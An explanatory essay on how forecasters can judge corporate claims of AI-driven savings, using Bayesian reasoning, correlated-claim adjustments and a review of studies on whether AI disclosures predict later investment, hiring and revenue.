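News that some company has reported a big gain should barely move a forecast. Suppose each of 500 companies independently has a 3% chance of publishing an impressive figure if AI's effect is large and a 1% chance if it is small. The chance that at least one publishes is nearly 100% if the effect is large and 99.3% if it is small. The number of companies that publish is more informative, since the forecaster would expect about 15 if the effect is large and five if it is small.

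### Ten similar claims

If ten banks made the voluntary claim and the claims were independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The chance of a large effect would rise from 30% to 96%. But if all ten banks bought the same assistant and estimated hours saved with the same questionnaire from its vendor, any error in the questionnaire would affect all ten claims. If it reported twice the true saving, for example, every bank's figure would be doubled, and the tenth claim would add very little to the first.

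A common statistical approximation for this is:

Equivalent number of independent claims = number of claims ÷ (1 + (number of claims − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly the claims tend to be wrong together.

| Correlation | Ten claims are worth | Chance of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between claims, even a thousand of them would be worth less than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI value figures, but it is probably well above zero.

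Companies share incentives, for example. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared companies whose chief executives gain the most from a rise in the share price with those whose chief executives gain the least. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the second, but hired hardly any more AI staff. An updated version of the study also found that companies talked more about AI in the week before they sold new shares, again without hiring to match.

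Many companies may sound optimistic partly because the same few AI models help write their claims. *More Than Human* found that companies widely use AI to help write what they say on earnings calls, and that the AI-generated language is more positive. The study did not find that managers used AI-generated language to mislead investors.

A forecaster who already has ten vendor-supported claims would therefore learn more from one randomised experiment than from an eleventh claim.

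### What makes a figure informative

A feature of a published figure is useful if companies with small gains from AI would struggle to produce it. The table ranks eight such features and uses them to score two invented claims. In the first, a bank tells investors that AI will save it $500 million a year by 2029. In the second, an insurer reports that AI saved it $5 million after costs, against a target of $20 million. This is the third year running that the insurer has reported a net saving from AI.

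| Feature, most informative first | Why it helps | Bank's forecast | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised | A company can forecast a gain before it has any | No | Yes |
| Checked outside, including the baseline | A reviewer can reject an inflated saving | No | Yes |
| Against the speaker's interest | The company has little reason to invent it | No | Yes |
| Net of cost | A large gross benefit can leave nothing | No | Yes |
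| Company-wide | The company can't pick its best project | Yes | Yes |
| Reconciled to the accounts | Duplicate savings are easier to spot | No | Yes |
| Costly if false | Executives have a reason to be careful | Partly | Partly |
| Stable in definition | Growth can't come from counting more things | Unknown | Yes |

The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much each feature adds. The penalty for misreporting ranks low because enforcement is slow and rarely covers selectively chosen figures. A stable definition ranks last because it matters little for a single figure, but it would rank near the top for a forecaster who wants to know how fast savings are growing.

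The bank could make its forecast almost regardless of what AI has done so far. If the bank had a 55% chance of making the forecast when AI's effect is large and a 50% chance when it is small, the forecast would raise the probability of a large effect only from 30% to 32%.

The insurer's figure is much more informative, and it should lower the estimate. Some insurers will gain little even if AI transforms the economy, so a result this disappointing might have a 30% chance if the effect is large and a 60% chance if it is small. With those numbers, the chance of a large effect falls to 18%. A forecaster who gave more weight to larger savings would misjudge both claims.

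Few real figures have most of these features. DBS's S$1 billion figure comes closer than most, but no outside check of it has been published, so a ratio of 6 would be far too high.

### Whether AI disclosures predict later results

The likelihood ratios above are guesses. The best way to improve them would be to check how companies that published large AI savings performed afterwards, but too few companies publish such figures for a good test. Researchers have instead tested whether companies that talk more about AI, or describe it more concretely, go on to invest more, hire more or perform better.

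#### Investment and hiring

As a group, companies that spoke positively about AI increased their capital investment about 25 percentage points faster than the rest over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Kalyani and Li (2026) in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* They scored each company by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones in what it said about AI on its earnings calls, then dividing by the length of the call. They classed a company as AI-positive if its score was well above the long-run average. Almost 25% of US public companies qualified by the third quarter of 2025.

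Kalyani, who also worked on the St. Louis Fed's study of earnings calls, told Fortune (2026), "We trust what people do, not what they say." The rule is sensible, but most of the investment came from four companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The largest AI-positive companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of the group's investment growth in 2025, and many smaller ones did not invest significantly more. The study is therefore good evidence that a few very large companies are building data centres, but it provides little evidence about whether a bank's AI tools save money.

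Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, measured how closely the wording of earnings calls resembled the abstracts of influential computer science papers. A company that knows little about AI can mention it more easily than it can sound like a research paper. When a company's similarity score rose by one standard deviation, its capital spending grew about 1 percentage point faster, starting the next quarter and lasting about a year. Soto found no effect on sales per employee in the same year or any of the next three. But much of the data predates generative AI, so the result can't rule out gains from recent tools.

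Companies' talk about AI predicts their hiring less reliably. Li compared what 721 US non-technology companies said about developing AI in-house with the jobs on their employees' résumés. Companies that talked more about AI later employed more AI staff than other companies. But an increase in a company's own talk about AI did not predict an increase in its AI staff over the next two years. Large, well-funded companies probably both talk more about AI and hire more AI staff, which would explain why the link appears only in comparisons between companies.

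Talk about AI did predict AI hiring within companies before 2019. It may have become less informative as investors came to expect every company to discuss AI. Li's updated version reports 246 cases in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. Share prices rose slightly after AI talk in general, but the gain reversed within a year.

#### Revenue, productivity and margins

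Cao, Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. They studied the annual reports of 4,290 US companies from 2010 to 2023 and found that those disclosing uses of AI had about 16% higher sales the following year, as well as lower costs relative to sales.

But the researchers compared companies with others in the same broad industry and year, not with their own past results. They adjusted for total assets and several other characteristics, but not for previous sales. Suppose one retailer always sells 16% more than another with the same assets, and also happens to write about AI. The study would link its disclosure to 16% higher sales even if its sales never grew. So the finding is more useful for describing which companies disclose AI than for predicting how those companies will do afterwards.

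In *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how concretely about 500 large US companies described AI in their annual reports, from buzzwords only to working systems with measured results. Revenue grew 8 percentage points faster at companies with the most concrete descriptions than at those with the least concrete, after adjusting for sector, size and earlier growth. The researchers are Carnegie Mellon students who worked with Larridin, a company that sells AI adoption scores.

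This supports giving more weight to specific claims, though growing companies may simply have more AI projects to describe. Among the 196 companies with complete data, the difference fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no link between concreteness and profit margins, and Larridin's own scores did not predict revenue growth once they adjusted for company size.

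*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) is the best-designed test. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to find companies around the world that described using or investing in AI on their earnings calls for two quarters in a row. They then matched 1,296 of these adopters with same-sector companies that had similar size, margins and growth but had never reported adopting AI, and compared each pair before and after adoption.

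| Difference in yearly outcomes, adopters minus matched companies | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Employment growth | −0.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (marginal) |
| Profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation | −0.4 points (not significant) | +2.2 points (marginal) |

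The change in revenue per employee fits a J-curve, in which early costs are followed by gains. But the 95% confidence interval for the recent gain runs from about −0.1 to 3.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The margin result is weaker than it looks, because adopters' margins were already moving differently from those of their matched companies before they adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini also warn that rising interest rates and cost-cutting in the technology sector could have affected the recent figures.

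In China, companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it became less productive afterward, according to *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026). The paper leaves out the tables behind this result, so the finding deserves little weight.

#### BCG's measure of AI use

Boston Consulting Group tried to avoid relying on what companies say by scoring more than 600 US public companies on the AI tools they use, their staff's AI skills and how widely they have deployed AI (Pidun, Job and colleagues, 2026, *AI Talk Is Cheap. Value Creation Is Rare*). It classed only 6% as leaders. Over three years, the leaders' shareholder returns were 9.3 percentage points above the sample median, after adjusting for industry. Revenue per employee also grew 4 points faster at the leaders than at the companies with the lowest scores.

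BCG advises companies on AI and has an interest in showing that serious adoption pays. The 6% is only about 40 companies, and the returns cover the past three years rather than the period after BCG scored them. A company that was already growing quickly could afford more AI specialists, and would appear to have succeeded because of them. Companies in the tier just below the leaders scored almost as high on tools and deployment as the leaders, but their returns were only 0.6 points above the median, which is odd if AI itself produces the gains. The leaders stood out mainly for their staff, so skilled employees may explain their success as much as AI does.

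Pidun and colleagues think the gains don't show up in national data because so few companies are leaders. The arithmetic is plausible, since if 6% of companies improve 4 points faster and the rest don't, the average across all companies is only 0.24 points faster.

They also found that investors reward companies just for talking about AI. Even among companies that used AI least, those that discussed it on earnings calls got about 1 percentage point more of their shareholder return from a higher valuation. Companies therefore have a reason to talk about AI whether or not they gain anything from using it.

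Together, the studies suggest that forecasters should assign a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 to a concrete report of AI in use, and one very close to 1 to general enthusiasm. They give no reason to take the size of a published saving at face value.

### What company figures can support

One well-documented case can establish that a gain is possible. FedEx's surcharge revenue shows that an AI process can raise a company's income, regardless of the results at companies that published none. Company figures are also reasonable evidence of whether AI helps or hurts at a specific task, especially when an experiment on similar work finds an effect in the same direction, as in software development.

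They can also help with timing. In the filings Karasan studied, reports of AI in use began to rise sharply about a year after general mentions of AI did.

Disclosures also give a fair picture of which sectors use AI most. In Soto's study, AI discussion grew fastest after ChatGPT's release in sectors such as education, information and professional services. Companies in these three sectors also reported relatively high adoption in a Census Bureau survey, from 10% to 35%. But companies in a sector can discuss AI without gaining from it. Soto notes that Chegg, an education company, launched an AI tutor in 2023 after ChatGPT began to compete with its study guides. Its share price fell 99% between 2021 and late 2024.

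Company figures can't supply the average gain, because the average also depends on companies that published nothing. Confidential surveys are better for estimating it, although they measure opinions. Experiments are the best way to find out whether AI caused a gain and how large it was. Only official data can show whether gains at some companies outweigh losses at others and raise the national total.

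### The case for using them anyway

The alternatives all arrive late. Statisticians revise productivity figures for years, and the model tested in an experiment can be obsolete by the time the results appear. Companies report every quarter and can describe a single call centre or coding team, while national data cover whole industries. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* used earnings calls because they give real-time information about individual companies.

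Waiting for better data also carries risks. San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) argues in *The AI Moment?* that central bankers need early indicators from business as well as official data to set monetary policy well. If AI is raising productivity, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and a central bank that learns this three years late may have kept interest rates too high.

Biased figures can still reveal a trend if the bias is stable. Suppose published gains are always five times the true average. If they rise from 10% to 20%, the true average has risen from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who knew only that the ratio was constant could still tell that the true average had doubled. But the bias probably changes as more companies publish and investors' expectations shift. Following a group of companies that have reported on the same definition for several years would reduce this problem.

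This is a good argument for using company figures, but not for giving them much weight. In the earlier example, a voluntary claim should move the forecast from 30% to 39%. Staying at 30% would ignore the information in the claim, and moving to 72% would treat the claim as if someone had checked it.

### A test of published claims

Forecasters could find out how much weight these figures deserve by keeping a register of claims and comparing them with later accounts. For each claim, they would record:

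- the date, exact wording and amount
- the period it covers, and whether the gain is realised or expected
- whether it is gross or net, and what the company counts as AI
- the baseline, the AI vendor and any outside check
- any later change to the definition, or the date the company stopped publishing.

They should enter each claim when the company makes it, before anyone knows the results. For each company that made a claim, they also need a similar one that didn't. This matching can change the result. In an earlier draft of Rice and Guerrini's work, a simple comparison of adopters with other companies found no effect on employment, while a matched comparison found that employment grew about 1 point more slowly at adopters.

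Forecasters can next turn each claim into a prediction. A company with costs of $20 billion that claims $400 million a year in new net savings should see its costs fall by 2% relative to its matched company, if both produce as much as before. Where possible, forecasters should use cost per parcel, insurance claim or customer rather than cost per dollar of revenue, which would not show savings that a company passes on through lower prices.

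If 50 companies claimed average savings of 2% and their costs fell by an average of 0.6% relative to their matched companies, forecasters could count similar claims in future at about 30% of their stated value. They could also calculate this share separately for checked and unchecked claims, or for each vendor, to replace the ranking above with a measured one.

The test would need many companies, because costs vary for many reasons. If the difference in cost growth between two matched companies has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, forecasters would need about 32 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 2%, and about 500 for a saving of 0.5%. Bank of America's $800 million is about 0.6% of its revenue, so forecasters could use a register to judge claims of that size as a group, but not to show whether that particular claim was true.

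The register would also provide the probabilities for Bayes' rule. Suppose that after two years, 60 of the 100 companies whose costs improved most had published a large AI figure, compared with 40 of the other 100. The likelihood ratio for whether a company itself had improved would be 1.5, this time based on data. For national productivity, the ratio should be closer to 1, since a company can gain at its rivals' expense.

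Forecasters could first check claims from late 2026 against a full year of accounts in early 2028. They could start sooner with older claims, provided they search old transcripts for every claim, including those that companies later dropped or people have forgotten.
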